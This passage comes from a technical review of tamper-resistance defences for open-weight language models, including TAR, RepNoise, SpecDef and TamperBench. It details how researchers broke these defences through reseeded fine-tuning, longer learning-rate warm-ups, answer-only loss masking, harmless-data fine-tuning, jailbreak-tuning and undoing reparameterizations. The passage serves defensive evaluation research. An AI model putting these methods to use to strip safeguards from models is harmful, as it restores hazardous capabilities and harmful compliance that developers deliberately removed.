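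| MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

MSD gave the best protection against the union, but its accuracy without an attack was 9 percentage points below that of the network trained only against $\ell_2$. The $\ell_2$ network also shows that protection can extend when none of the four arguments applies, since it classified 46.6% of images correctly under $\ell_1$ attacks although neither ball contains the other. Nobody could have predicted this figure from its $\ell_2$ result. The network trained only against $\ell_1$ did badly even against $\ell_1$ attacks. It had looked reasonably strong against gradient-based attacks like those used in training, but failed against attacks that don't need gradients.

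Training on the average of the attacks worked better here than training on the worst, even though the aim was to resist the worst. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, training on the worst attack worked better. Defenders can only approximate the worst attack during training, so training on it doesn't always give the best protection against it. TAR's use of an average in training is therefore easier to justify than reporting an average in tests.

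#### Attacks that combine members of the union

A union contains each attack separately, but an attacker can also mix them. Tramèr and Boneh tested an attacker who splits the allowed change between two types of attack. For a linear classifier and two norm balls, mixing gains nothing, because the effect of a mixture is a weighted average of the two separate effects and can't exceed the larger one. Mixing $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ changes also gained little against the CIFAR-10 network, lowering its accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%.

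Mixing $\ell_\infty$ changes with small rotations and shifts lowered accuracy further, from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST, although the networks had been trained against both types.

These attackers had to divide one allowance between two methods. Someone who holds a model's weights can use both in full, for example by fine-tuning the model and then editing it directly. Evaluators have to measure case by case how much a combination adds. Against TAR, adding a changed input to Kuo and colleagues' direct edit barely raised its success rate.

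Later work has reduced the computation needed to train against unions of attacks without removing the trade-offs between types of robustness. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) uses the convex-hull argument to justify training against only $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$, since a linear classifier that withstands both also has some protection against attacks in the norms between them. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) still describes these trade-offs as inherent, and notes that the computation required can become significant when there are many attack types.

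### Does a larger training set of attacks help against new ones?

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained 48 networks against eight attacks at various strengths, using 100 classes from the ImageNet photo collection. They then tested each network against attacks it had not trained on, including simulated fog and snow, warping, and changes to a compressed version of the image. They scored a network's accuracy relative to the best accuracy they achieved by training directly against the same attack, which counts as 100. The table shows networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes, measured on a pixel scale of 0 to 255.

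| Training radius | Accuracy, no attack | Score against $\ell_\infty$ | Mean score against six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Protection against the other six attacks rose along with protection against $\ell_\infty$ attacks up to a radius of 4, but fell beyond a radius of 8, even though each larger ball contains all the smaller ones. A developer who tested only $\ell_\infty$ attacks would have chosen a radius of 16, which gave less protection against the other six than a radius of 4 did.

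Training against $\ell_2$ changes gave a higher mean score of 50.7. Adding $\ell_\infty$ attacks to that training doubled the computation and raised the score only to 50.9. Kang and colleagues also found that AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of ordinary image alterations instead of attacks, raised a standard network's score from 13.2 to 23.2 without lowering its accuracy on unaltered images. This gain is smaller than that from training against attacks, but it required no model of the attacker. More recent work also tests networks on changes absent from training. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), for example, uses twelve adversarial attacks in three norms, as well as common kinds of image damage.

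### Which conditions can a defender check?

A defender can check whether the norm ball used by a defence includes an attack by comparing the ball's radius with the distance the attack could move the weights. For SAM-unlearning, the first full Adam step can leave the ball. A company that sells fine-tuning could keep the weights inside by moving them back to the edge after any step that leaves the ball, but a ball this small would leave customers almost no room to train. Nobody can enforce this limit on someone who has downloaded the weights.

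Even an attack that stays inside the ball might succeed, because SAM trains against an approximation of the worst point and so doesn't establish the maximum over $S$ that inclusion relies on. A more thorough search of the ball could expose a failure but couldn't rule one out. The defender can calculate norm conversions exactly, but with billions of weights the result is too small to be useful. Slack is the only one of the first three arguments that could extend protection to a realistic attack, and it depends on a value of $K$ that nobody can confirm. A single attack along which harm rises faster than $K$ allows would refute that value.

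For a defence that simulates attacks, such as TAR, $S$ contains only the weight changes that its simulated runs produced. A new run with the same settings but different batches ends at different weights, so inclusion holds for little more than exact repeats of the simulated runs. Norm conversion doesn't apply, because the defence doesn't specify a norm.

Slack better describes what TAR achieved, because its protection lasted well beyond 64 steps. In a model with 8 billion weights, extending an Adam attack from 64 steps to 500 at a learning rate of 0.00002 can move the weights up to about 780 further in Euclidean distance. In the attacks where the loss stayed high, harm evidently rose very little over those extra steps. However, the Lipschitz bound requires harm to rise this slowly along every path the attacker could take, and TAR's results were less consistent for LoRA and for unfamiliar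 learning rates.

A union of attack sets is the easiest extension to check by experiment. Tamirisa and colleagues extended TAR's protection this way by adding an attack type that had broken earlier versions. A defender can run every attack on the list against the final weights, repeat each with several random seeds, and report the worst result. The test has to use the final weights because each round of training changes the weights that attacks start from, so an attack that failed before the last addition to the list may succeed after it.

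## What happens to defences when testers vary the attack?

A list of attacks never specifies every detail. For example, "500 steps of fine-tuning on biology text" leaves out the order of the examples, how the learning rate changes during the run, and which training program is used. An attacker can vary these details with almost no extra effort or compute. Several research teams have done so when testing published defences, using attacks that were about as short and took about as much compute as the developers' own. Many defences failed, even without the longer training that Zloczower and colleagues used.

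A defence can pass its developers' tests and fail a later one for three reasons:

- The developers' test was too weak. The attack set in their claim contained a successful attack all along, but they didn't find it.
- The new attack lies outside that set. The claim may still be true, but it doesn't cover what the attacker did.
- The outcome depends on chance. The same attack works on some runs and fails on others, and the developers happened to see it fail.

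If a defence seemed to work because the test was weak, testers need a better search for attacks, and if the result was due to chance, they need more repeats. If the defence fails against an attack outside the set of attacks considered, developers need a different defence or a narrower claim. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares such a claim to the security rating of a safe. A TL-15 rating means only that the safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

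### Repeating the same attack

Qi and colleagues retested two defences, TAR and RepNoise. RepNoise, introduced in *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024), trains a model to produce activations resembling random noise in every layer when it processes harmful text, while keeping its performance on harmless text. In the original tests, the attacker fine-tuned a Llama-2 chat model with 7 billion weights on up to 10,000 harmful questions and answers, at three learning rates. A classifier scored the harmfulness of the model's answers from 0 to 1. After fine-tuning, the defended model scored between 0.08 and 0.13, and the undefended one between 0.47 and 0.74.

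The original code presented the examples in a fixed order and always chose the model's most probable next token, so repeating an attack gave the same result. Qi and colleagues kept the published weights, code, data and settings, but shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. The published scores fell within the range of their results. But at the two higher learning rates, the most harmful of the five runs produced a model almost as harmful as the undefended one.

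TAR gave a similar result. Qi and colleagues repeated three of the original 1,000-step attacks five times each, using different random seeds (the numbers that determine a program's random choices). TAR's developers had reported that two of these attacks left accuracy on the hazardous-biology test near guessing, and that the third raised it to about 45%. In the new runs, the highest accuracy for each attack was above 60%, compared with about 71% for the undefended model. Qi and colleagues estimate that the most demanding of these attacks took about 9 × 10¹⁷ operations, which would cost less than $2 per run at the prices assumed earlier.

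Tamirisa and colleagues found a fault in their own tests. Their data-loading software had replaced the seeds they chose with a default one, so every order of examples in the tests had also occurred during TAR's training. The tests therefore gave little evidence about unfamiliar orders. After correcting the fault, they got the result described earlier, in which resistance held for 500 steps and then varied across five 1,000-step runs. They also saw consistent resistance over 500 steps in nearly all their other attacks. They reduced their claim from resistance for up to 5,000 steps in the first version of the paper to hundreds of steps in the revised one.

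The two sets of results are compatible because the three repeated attacks ran twice as long as the period in which TAR's corrected results were stable. Together, the results support two of the three explanations. The wide spread between runs shows that chance mattered, and the original test was too weak to reveal this because the training and test orders overlapped.

#### How many repeats are enough?

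If an attack works on one run in five, a developer who tries it once has an 80% chance of seeing it fail, but an attacker who tries it ten times has an 89% chance of at least one success. A few repeats can still miss an attack that often works. Three runs in a row will all fail about 5% of the time if the attack works on 63% of runs, as will five in a row if it works on 45%. Tamirisa and colleagues now repeat each attack three times and report the average. This can expose a very unreliable defence, but an attack that works on a third of runs could easily go unnoticed.

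Chance can also change which defence looks better. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that RepNoise is sensitive to the random seed. In November 2026, *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* reported results from rerunning RepNoise and the paper's own method, BECON, with three seeds on the two attacks in which RepNoise had originally done better. The table gives harmful scores in percent.

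| Attack | Defence | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 passes over the data | RepNoise | 15.7 | 44.4 | 36.9 | 32.3 | 14.8 |
| 20 passes over the data | BECON | 27.5 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 25.6 | 1.7 |
| Learning rate of 0.00005 | RepNoise | 9.6 | 46.2 | 42.2 | 32.7 | 20.1 |
| Learning rate of 0.00005 | BECON | 34.3 | 33.1 | 32.9 | 33.4 | 0.8 |

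The original comparison used only the first seed, which was the only one that favoured RepNoise. In the second attack, the two averages were almost equal, but the worst result was 46.2% for RepNoise and 34.3% for BECON. Random variation can help either the attacker or the developer, depending on where it comes from. Qi and colleagues attacked fixed weights, so all the variation came from the attack, and an attacker can keep trying until a run succeeds. If the variation comes from training the defence, the developer has the advantage, because they can train several versions and release the one that resists best. They would need to test each version thoroughly, because otherwise they might choose the one that was luckiest in testing.

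### Running the attack better

Some attacks in the original tests were weaker than they needed to be. When the RepNoise code fine-tuned a model on harmful answers, it calculated the loss on every token, including the questions and the padding (filler tokens that make texts in a batch equally long). Part of each update therefore didn't train the model to produce harmful answers. Qi and colleagues used Hugging Face's widely used training program instead and calculated the loss only on the answers, keeping the model, data and main settings the same. The defended model then became as harmful as the undefended one, and results varied less between runs. The same program also made attacks on TAR more reliable.

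Rosati and colleagues claimed that their defence resisted harmful fine-tuning, but the new attack, which used their own data and learning rates, succeeded so consistently that chance is an unlikely explanation. This is strong evidence that their original test was weak.

#### A gentler start

Qi and colleagues then changed the learning-rate schedule of one of the original attacks on TAR. That attack raised the rate gradually at the start (a warm-up) and then held it constant. They made the warm-up longer and let the rate fall afterwards. The original attack sometimes failed, but the modified one always recovered most of the model's accuracy on hazardous biology, with the same number of steps and almost the same computation.

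Qi and colleagues chose to make the first steps smaller after looking at how TAR works. In the original attacks, the gradients were extremely large during the first few steps, and the attacker's loss jumped. The researchers suspect that the resulting weight changes damaged the model so badly that it couldn't recover the hazardous knowledge. Smaller first steps largely avoided the jump, and the loss then fell smoothly towards zero.

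Tamirisa and colleagues instead interpret the high loss as evidence that TAR works as intended. In one of their 1,000-step attacks, the model's predictions stayed close to maximum entropy for about 200 steps, which is what TAR trains for. Both accounts could be right. TAR may have found weights from which an ordinary attack quickly ruins the model's predictions, without making the knowledge hard to recover with a gentler attack. None of the attacks in TAR's biosecurity training used a warm-up, so the model wasn't trained to resist one.

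A long warm-up was outside the set of attacks TAR trained against, which explains why the defence failed. But it was within the threat model, which covered fine-tuning in general up to a limit on computation. The warm-ups the developers tested were shorter, so their test was too weak to support their claim.

#### Varying the learning rate

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, used a range of learning rates to attack models protected by ten earlier methods. They counted the steps until the model answered more than 60% of the hazardous-biology questions correctly, and averaged the counts over three seeds. The table includes the unlearning method NPO with and without SAM.

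| Model | 0.000001 | 0.000005 | 0.000008 | 0.00001 | 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 93 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| RepNoise | not reached | 40 | 30 | 30 | 33 |
| NPO | not reached | 66 | 46 | 40 | 46 |
| NPO with SAM | not reached | 73 | 46 | 43 | 63 |
| TAR | not reached | 126 | 76 | 66 | 66 |

At the lowest rate, the attacks on defended models ended after 510 steps without reaching 60%. TAR had risen only from 29% to 31%, while NPO with SAM had reached 46%. A developer who tested only this rate could have reported that TAR withstood 500 steps, even though an attacker who tried all five rates would need about 66 steps to reach 60%.

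TAR still slowed the attack more than the other defences in the table. At the highest rate, attacking it took more than six times as many steps as attacking the undefended model, which started at only 48% and so also needed some training to reach 60%. Adding SAM to NPO had little effect. At the middle rates, it changed the recovery time by 0 to 7 steps, well within the variation between runs. At the highest rate, the difference was 17 steps, but the results also varied more between runs.

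Even TAR may not have lasting resistance at the lowest learning rate. With Adam, the learning rate times the number of steps gives an upper estimate of how far each weight can move. At the three middle rates, TAR passed 60% when this product was a little over 0.0006. At the lowest rate, the product reached only about 0.0005 after 510 steps, so the attack may have ended just before it would have succeeded. But distance can't be the whole explanation, because NPO with SAM passed 60% at about 0.0004 at the middle rates and was still below 60% at 0.0005 at the lowest rate.

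The sweep shows that TAR's recovery time can be far shorter than 500 steps at ordinary learning rates. This seems to conflict with TAR's corrected tests, which found 500 steps of resistance and mostly used rates of 0.00002 and 0.00004. The sweep doesn't directly refute that result, because the teams used different versions of Llama and different attack settings. The sweep also included a model with filtered pretraining data, which took 126 steps at the highest rate, and SpecDef, the paper's own method, which makes training break down.

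### Changing the questions

A test can also underestimate harm because it measures the model's knowledge badly. The standard version of the hazardous-biology test presents each multiple-choice question as plain text and checks which of the letters A to D the model gives the highest probability. On this test, the first published TAR model did no better than guessing. Qi and colleagues put the same questions into Llama's usual chat format and had people or GPT-4o read the full answers. Accuracy rose to over 45% without any fine-tuning.

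Tamirisa and colleagues traced this weakness to their training data. The text meant to preserve the model's general abilities contained a lot of the biology material that TAR was supposed to suppress. They removed that material and trained a second version, whose accuracy stayed near chance in both formats.

But the second version also gave garbled answers to harmless biology questions, such as what microbiology is. Qi and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is high when another language model predicts the text poorly. Average perplexity was 3.8 for the undefended model, 5.0 for the first TAR model and 16.4 for the second. The table shows the second TAR model's results, in percent, on a wider set of tests they ran afterwards.

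| Test | Undefended | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 65.7 | 55.0 |
| School mathematics | 74.4 | 4.8 |
| Programming | 54.7 | 21.1 |
| Harmful requests answered, SORRY-Bench | 22.2 | 32.2 |
| Harmful requests answered, HEx-PHI | 4.3 | 18.8 |

TAR's developers had measured the loss of general ability mainly with the general-knowledge test, where the loss looks tolerable. But a model that can no longer do school mathematics may not be useful enough to release. TAR also made the model more willing to answer harmful requests on subjects other than biosecurity, which a developer testing only biosecurity would have missed. This may have happened because TAR's training weakened the model's existing refusals.

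### Fine-tuning on harmless data

If a defence has removed harmful knowledge, training on unrelated material shouldn't bring it back. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the RepNoise model on only 100 harmless examples, either from a set that taught it to adopt an obedient persona or from an ordinary instruction dataset. After training on either, the model answered many harmful questions again.

Rosati and colleagues claim that RepNoise's protection extends to unseen harmful data only if that data comes from the same distribution as the data used in the defence. This attack falls outside that claim, so the result doesn't refute it, but it does cast doubt on the explanation that RepNoise works by removing harmful information.

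Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the TAR model only on biology text that the defence was supposed to leave alone. With the gentler learning-rate schedule, this largely restored the model's accuracy on hazardous biology. TAR's developers had tested two attacks that used the same text, so their claims for the defence covered this data, but they had not tested it in combination with the new schedule.

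The mean in the original TAR paper also gave little weight to the defence's weakness against LoRA, which its developers had found themselves. Of the 28 attacks averaged, 20 fine-tuned the model on the same collection of biology text with different settings. Only two used LoRA, and both largely broke the defence.

### Searching for the strongest attack

Retesting each defence by hand is slow, and the results are hard to compare. TamperBench, the set of tests by Hossain and colleagues, automates the search. It gives the attacker full access to the model and measures how far its refusals break down. The main comparison covers 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, including five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and nine attacks:

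- two kinds of fine-tuning on harmless data, one of which uses LoRA;
- six kinds of harmful fine-tuning, including three forms of jailbreak-tuning, which borrows from the prompts people use to get around refusals;
- one attack that changes the model's internal representations while it runs and leaves the weights alone.

Software tries 40 combinations of settings for each pair of model and attack, or 7,560 trials in all. It then picks the most harmful result that stays within the 10% limit on lost MMLU-Pro accuracy. Without that limit, it would have selected an attack on Qwen3-8B that cut the model's accuracy from 59% to 18%. The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects whether the model complied and whether its answer was specific and convincing.

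All 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one attack. The most effective attack overall, a form of jailbreak-tuning that exploits conflicts between a model's objectives, averaged 0.84 and produced the highest score on 14 of the models. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning was nearly as effective, averaging 0.82 when it updated all the weights and 0.81 with LoRA. The other three harmful fine-tuning attacks averaged between 0.76 and 0.79. A developer therefore can't protect a model by blocking one unusual technique.

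Ordinary models did not rank consistently by harmfulness after an attack. Qwen3 models with instruction and safety training were generally less harmful than the versions without it, while Llama 3 models showed the opposite pattern. The Llama difference seemed to arise because the trained models gave better answers to harmful requests, since both versions refused about equally often.

TAR had the clearest effect among the five defended models, lowering the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76. But before any attack, the TAR model's MMLU-Pro accuracy was about 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended model. CRL, which trains a model to keep its representations of harmful and harmless text apart, reduced the damage from harmless fine-tuning but gave almost no protection against deliberate attacks.

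Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to each of three models. Booster, CRL and two others changed the average score under deliberate attacks by at most 0.04 on two of the models. T-Vaccine and CTRL lowered the Llama models' MMLU-Pro accuracy to between 7% and 9%, no better than guessing among ten answers, yet the attacked models still scored at least 0.70 for harmfulness. The 10% limit doesn't reveal this loss of accuracy because it is measured against the defended model, which had already lost its abilities.

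#### Telling a weak test from a narrow defence

Failures in a benchmark like this don't by themselves show whether the developers tested badly or had a weaker attacker in mind. A further experiment by Hossain and colleagues separates these explanations. They limited a LoRA attack to 64 steps and data that was only 2% harmful, and searched for its most effective settings against undefended models. They then tuned two defences, Booster and a version of TAR, to resist that attack. Finally, they searched again on each defended model, both for the best attack within those limits and for the best full-strength attack.

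On Qwen3-8B, tuning Booster cut the harmfulness score under the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Poor testing probably doesn't explain the drop, because testers searched again for an effective version of the weak attack after the tuning. A drop this large is also unlikely to be chance. Under the full-strength attack, every defended model scored at least 0.82, with or without tuning. That attack succeeded because it was outside the set of attacks Booster had been tuned to resist.

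The results were less clear on other models. Tuning lowered Booster's score on Llama-3-8B only from 0.56 to 0.41, so some of the weak attacks it was meant to stop still worked. A search of 40 trials can also miss the best attack, so even the 0.07 on Qwen3-8B may underestimate what a determined attacker could achieve with 64 steps.

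## Can resistance be proved for a whole family of attacks?

A successful test attack puts an upper limit on the number of fine-tuning steps needed to undo a safeguard. If one run restores hazardous knowledge in 66 steps, an attacker needs at most 66, and a better attack might need only 10. A lower limit requires a proof, because it has to hold for attacks that nobody has tried.

In their October 2026 paper on removing information from models, Rosati and colleagues distinguish two kinds of certificate. An attack-relative certificate is a lower bound on recovery time for one attack with a specified optimizer, learning rate and set of trainable weights. A certificate for a family of attacks has to hold for the fastest attack in the family. For both kinds, the defender calculates some property of the released weights and uses it to derive a minimum number of steps to recovery.

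In the single-weight model from the first section, an attack with a learning rate of 0.1 takes 22 steps from a distance of 1. Lower rates take longer, so 22 steps is a certificate for every plain gradient attack with a rate of at most 0.1. If the family includes rates up to 0.5, the certificate drops to 4 steps. With rates up to 1, it drops to one step, which any successful attack needs anyway.

Nobody can solve a large model exactly like this, but a simple argument still gives a certificate for a family. Suppose that the gradient of the attacker's loss is never longer than $G$ anywhere the attack can take the weights. A plain gradient step with a rate of at most $\eta$ then moves the weights by at most $\eta G$, and each unit of movement lowers the loss by at most $G$. No step can lower the loss by more than $\eta G^2$, so an attack that starts at loss $L_0$ and has to reach $\epsilon$ needs

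$$\tau\;\ge\;\frac{L_0-\epsilon}{\eta\,G^2}$$

steps. In the single-weight model $G$ is 1, and the bound guarantees at least 5 steps for rates up to 0.1. That is well below the true minimum of 22, but it covers the whole family. The difficulty is finding $G$. A defender can measure the gradient at release, but the bound needs a limit on every gradient the attacker could meet later.

### Why high curvature forces small steps

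Another approach is to make large learning rates unusable. Curvature is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its largest singular value, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, is the sharpest curvature in any direction.

Suppose a model has two weights, $u$ and $v$, and loss $\tfrac12(Cu^2+v^2)$, where $C$ is the curvature in the $u$ direction. A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $u$ by $1-\eta C$ and $v$ by $1-\eta$. If $\eta$ is greater than $2/C$, the first factor is below −1, so $u$ overshoots the minimum by more at every step and the loss grows without limit. With $C=10{,}000$, the learning rate has to stay below 0.0002. An attacker who needs to bring $v$ from 1 to 0.1 then takes at least 11,500 steps, compared with one step when $C=1$.

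High curvature slows the attack only if the attacker must make progress in a direction with much less curvature. If the harmful target lies in the sharply curved direction, high curvature can speed the attack up, as in the earlier two-weight model. An attacker who could set a separate rate for each direction would also need just one step.

### SpecDef

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati and colleagues show how a defender can raise curvature through the weight matrices. In a model with output $abcx$, the second derivative of the output with respect to $a$ and $c$ is $bx$, so a larger $b$ increases the curvature. They prove a similar result for deep networks, where the Hessian's largest singular value is at least that of a chosen weight matrix multiplied by factors that depend on the surrounding layers. The bound is weak if those layers mostly act in other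 directions.

Their method, SpecDef (short for spectral deformation), multiplies the largest singular values of a few weight matrices by a factor $\alpha$ and inserts extra layers that cancel the change. For a single weight $w$, this would mean replacing $w$ with $\alpha w$ followed by $1/\alpha$. This raises the curvature without changing the outputs. Treating ten layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took less than 15 seconds. Even with $\alpha$ at one billion, a treated model's scores on five standard tests changed by at most one percentage point.

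Computer arithmetic strengthens the defence. Many language models stop learning when the learning rate is below about 0.000001, because the updates are too small to have any effect. If the curvature rules out every higher rate, the attacker has no usable rate left.

Rosati and colleagues tested this on an 8-billion-weight Llama model that had been trained to unlearn hazardous biology. They changed 25 singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers. With $\alpha=10{,}000$ and AdamW, a common version of Adam, attacks at all five learning rates ruined the model within about ten steps. Its perplexity at least doubled, and its accuracy on the hazardous-biology test ended between 17% and 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The ten earlier defences all failed in the same sweep of learning rates.

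Too small a multiplier can help the attacker. When the attack used harmful questions and answers instead of biology, the unmodified model took 293 steps at the lowest learning rate to reach a harmful score of 60%. With a multiplier of $\alpha=10{,}000$, the attack ended after 13 steps on average, with a mean score of 62%, although perplexity doubled in at least one of the three runs. The only multiplier at which every run at every learning rate ruined the model was $\alpha=1{,}000{,}000$.

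Rosati and colleagues also tried three optimizers that adapt to the shape of the loss. Sophia and AdaHessian estimate the curvature for each weight and take smaller steps where it is high. Muon evens out the size of its updates across directions. The table gives the highest mean accuracy on hazardous biology at any of three learning rates. Attacks stopped once accuracy passed 60%.

| Optimizer | No SpecDef | $\alpha$ = 1,000 | $\alpha$ = 10,000 | $\alpha$ = 100,000 |
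|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 61% | 62% | 50% | 40% |
| AdaHessian | 66% | 47% | 23% | – |
| Sophia | 63% | 25% | – | – |

Muon did best. At $\alpha=1{,}000$, it needed fewer steps with SpecDef than without it (140 instead of 316 at its highest learning rate). At $\alpha=100{,}000$, every Muon run ruined the model.

These are strong results against someone who trains the model as released, and SpecDef's theory assumes the same attacker. A certificate would also need to show the minimum number of training steps an attack takes, but part of the theory only gives a number that is enough. Rosati and colleagues prove that curvature rises, and then use standard results on how many steps are enough for an optimizer to converge. Higher curvature raises that number, but the attack may still finish sooner. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* raises this objection to earlier curvature-based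 defences.

SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, because it raises curvature for all training data. That removes one of the main reasons for releasing weights.

### What an informed attacker pays

Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that someone who recognizes SpecDef can cancel the inserted layers. They then prove a limit that would apply even if the defender hid the change better. Let $M$ be the largest singular value of any weight matrix in a network of $n$ layers. For any whole number $k$, an attacker who knows the scheme can reduce it to

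$$M^{1/k}$$

by adding at most $(k-1)n$ layers, without changing the outputs. If $M$ is 10,000 and $k$ is 4, the result is 10, and the network ends up with at most four times as many layers.

If training works normally once the largest singular value is down to $m$, the attacker needs $k\ge\log M/\log m$, which grows much more slowly than $M$. The defender has to square $M$ to double the $k$ the attacker needs. With $m=10$, for example, raising $M$ from $10{,}000$ to $100{,}000{,}000$ raises the minimum $k$ from 4 to 8.

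Experiments on one treated layer of the Llama model agree with this. Without SpecDef, the attack took 80 steps to reach 60% accuracy.

| Multiplier $\alpha$ | Layers the attacker had to add | Steps to 60% accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 130 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 100 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 3 | 30 |

In these tests, training worked whenever the added layers cut the effective multiplier to about 316 or less, and failed whenever it was still 1,000 or more.

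Treating every layer makes the attack take more memory and time. Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to every layer of a model with 360 million weights. Without it, ten fine-tuning steps could remove the model's safeguard. SpecDef more than doubled the model's size, and undoing it then took about four times as many weights again at $\alpha=100{,}000$, six times at one million and ten times at ten million. In one of these cases, memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. If a similar defence and attack made an 8-billion-weight model 25 times as large, the 3,375-step run described earlier would cost about $13.50 instead of 54 cents.

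The proof assumes that inputs are bounded and that the parts of the network other than its weight matrices can't greatly amplify signals or gradients. Under these assumptions, only the weight matrices can raise curvature without limit, so every defence that relies on unlimited curvature is vulnerable to this attack. However, the theorem only establishes a limit on singular values, and the evidence that training returns to normal speed is experimental.

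Rosati and colleagues extend their conclusion to any defence that works by slowing convergence. This depends on ruling out two other ways to slow an attacker: trapping the attack in a region of high loss, and moving the released weights further from the harmful target. They argue that such traps are rare and hard to find, and that pretrained weights already lie close to good solutions for most tasks. These are good reasons for doubt, but they don't prove that no such defence can exist.

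### How a reparameterization alters gradient descent

SpecDef and the attack on it both change how the weights represent a model without changing its outputs. The effect on training is easiest to derive when the change multiplies the weights by an invertible matrix $A$ that leaves the loss the same, so that $L(A\theta)=L(\theta)$ for all $\theta$. The attacker replaces the released weights $\theta_0$ with $\theta'_0=A\theta_0$ and then trains:

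$$\theta'_{t+1}=\theta'_t-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta'_t)$$

To compare this with training in the original representation, write $\theta'_t=A\theta_t$. Differentiating both sides of $L(A\theta)=L(\theta)$ gives $A^\top\nabla L(A\theta)=\nabla L(\theta)$, so the gradient in the new representation is $(A^\top)^{-1}\nabla L(\theta_t)$. Substituting this into the update and multiplying by $A^{-1}$ gives

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,A^{-1}(A^\top)^{-1}\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

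This is gradient descent on the original weights with an extra matrix that multiplies the gradient at every step. If $A$ multiplies one group of weights by 10 and divides another by 10, the first group changes 100 times more slowly than before and the second 100 times faster. The formula holds throughout a run of plain gradient descent. Adam's steps hardly depend on the size of the gradient, so with Adam the slowdown and speedup would each be about a factor of 10.

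Rosati and colleagues derive a limit on certificates from this. If a certificate depends only on a property that reparameterization leaves unchanged, it gives the same guarantee for every version of the model, so the guarantee can't exceed the shortest recovery time among the versions. The limit applies to any certificate calculated from a model's outputs alone, because all the versions have the same outputs.

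Reparameterization changes the length of the gradient, so it changes the bound based on $G$. If the family includes attackers who reparameterize first, the defender has to use the largest $G$ among all the versions of the model those attackers could reach.

### Why removing information is not enough

Mutual information measures how much one random quantity reveals about another, and is zero when the two are independent. Perfect filtering reduces the mutual information between the model's weights and the excluded harmful data to zero, and perfect unlearning does the same for the model's internal representation and the correct answers to harmful questions. Reparameterization doesn't change the mutual information in either case, so the same limit applies to both methods.

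Rosati and colleagues also give an example in which recovery takes one step. The input $x$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the harmful answer is $x$ itself. The model outputs $ax$, and the defender releases it with $a=0$, so its output is always zero and reveals nothing about the answer. The attacker's loss is $\tfrac12(a-1)^2$, whose gradient at $a=0$ is −1, so one step with a learning rate of 1 sets $a$ to 1 and the loss to zero.

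The model can also have a second weight for a useful task. If the defender trains only that weight, and only on safe data, the released weights are independent of the harmful data as well. A certificate based on either kind of information therefore can't guarantee more than one step of resistance. The model recovers so quickly because the input already contains the answer, and $a$ only has to pass it through.

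When the starting weights reveal zero information, an attack may also never succeed. In the earlier two-weight model with output $abx$, $(a,b)=(0,1)$ and $(0,0)$ both reveal zero information. Gradient descent succeeds in one step from $(0,1)$, but it never moves from $(0,0)$ because the gradient there is zero. A small change to the weights would usually be enough to get it moving.

A model can also keep all the information about a harmful example and still take as long to fine-tune as one that never saw it. Suppose a model with one weight starts at zero and trains on 50 examples at a learning rate of 0.1. One example is harmful, with a target of 1 or −1, and the rest have a target of zero. If the harmful example comes first, the later ones shrink its effect on the weight to about 0.0006, but the sign of the weight still reveals the target exactly. Fine-tuning at the same rate then takes 22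 steps, the same as for a model that never saw the example. If the harmful example comes last, fine-tuning takes 21 steps.

Rosati and colleagues repeated the idea with a language model of 160 million weights. They froze most of it and set one trainable matrix to zero, so that its final layers gave no information about the topic of a news article. They released 14 versions with different internal scales but identical outputs. At full scale, the attacker typically reached 70% accuracy in one step. At 2% of that scale it took about 306 steps, and at 1.5% or less it took more than 500. But these figures are for a fixed learning rate. At any scale above zero, an attacker who raises the rate to compensate follows the same training path as at full scale.

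Unlearning can still slow recovery in practice. In a small BERT model, relearning two news categories took an average of 252 steps after unlearning, compared with 75 for a pretrained model that had never been trained on them. In one run, a reparameterization cut relearning after unlearning from 280 steps to 25.

### Deep Ignorance and its rerun

The strongest evidence for filtering as a defence comes from long attacks. O'Brien and colleagues attacked each model four times by fine-tuning it on two passes over a collection of biology papers, training all the weights in two attacks and using LoRA in the other two. Each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. They compared the filtered models with an unfiltered one of the same design, and with models protected by circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its processing of harmful text. The filtered models resisted tampering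 best in all but one comparison. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but restored nothing in the filtered models.

O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the standard test of hazardous biology knowledge, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer separately.

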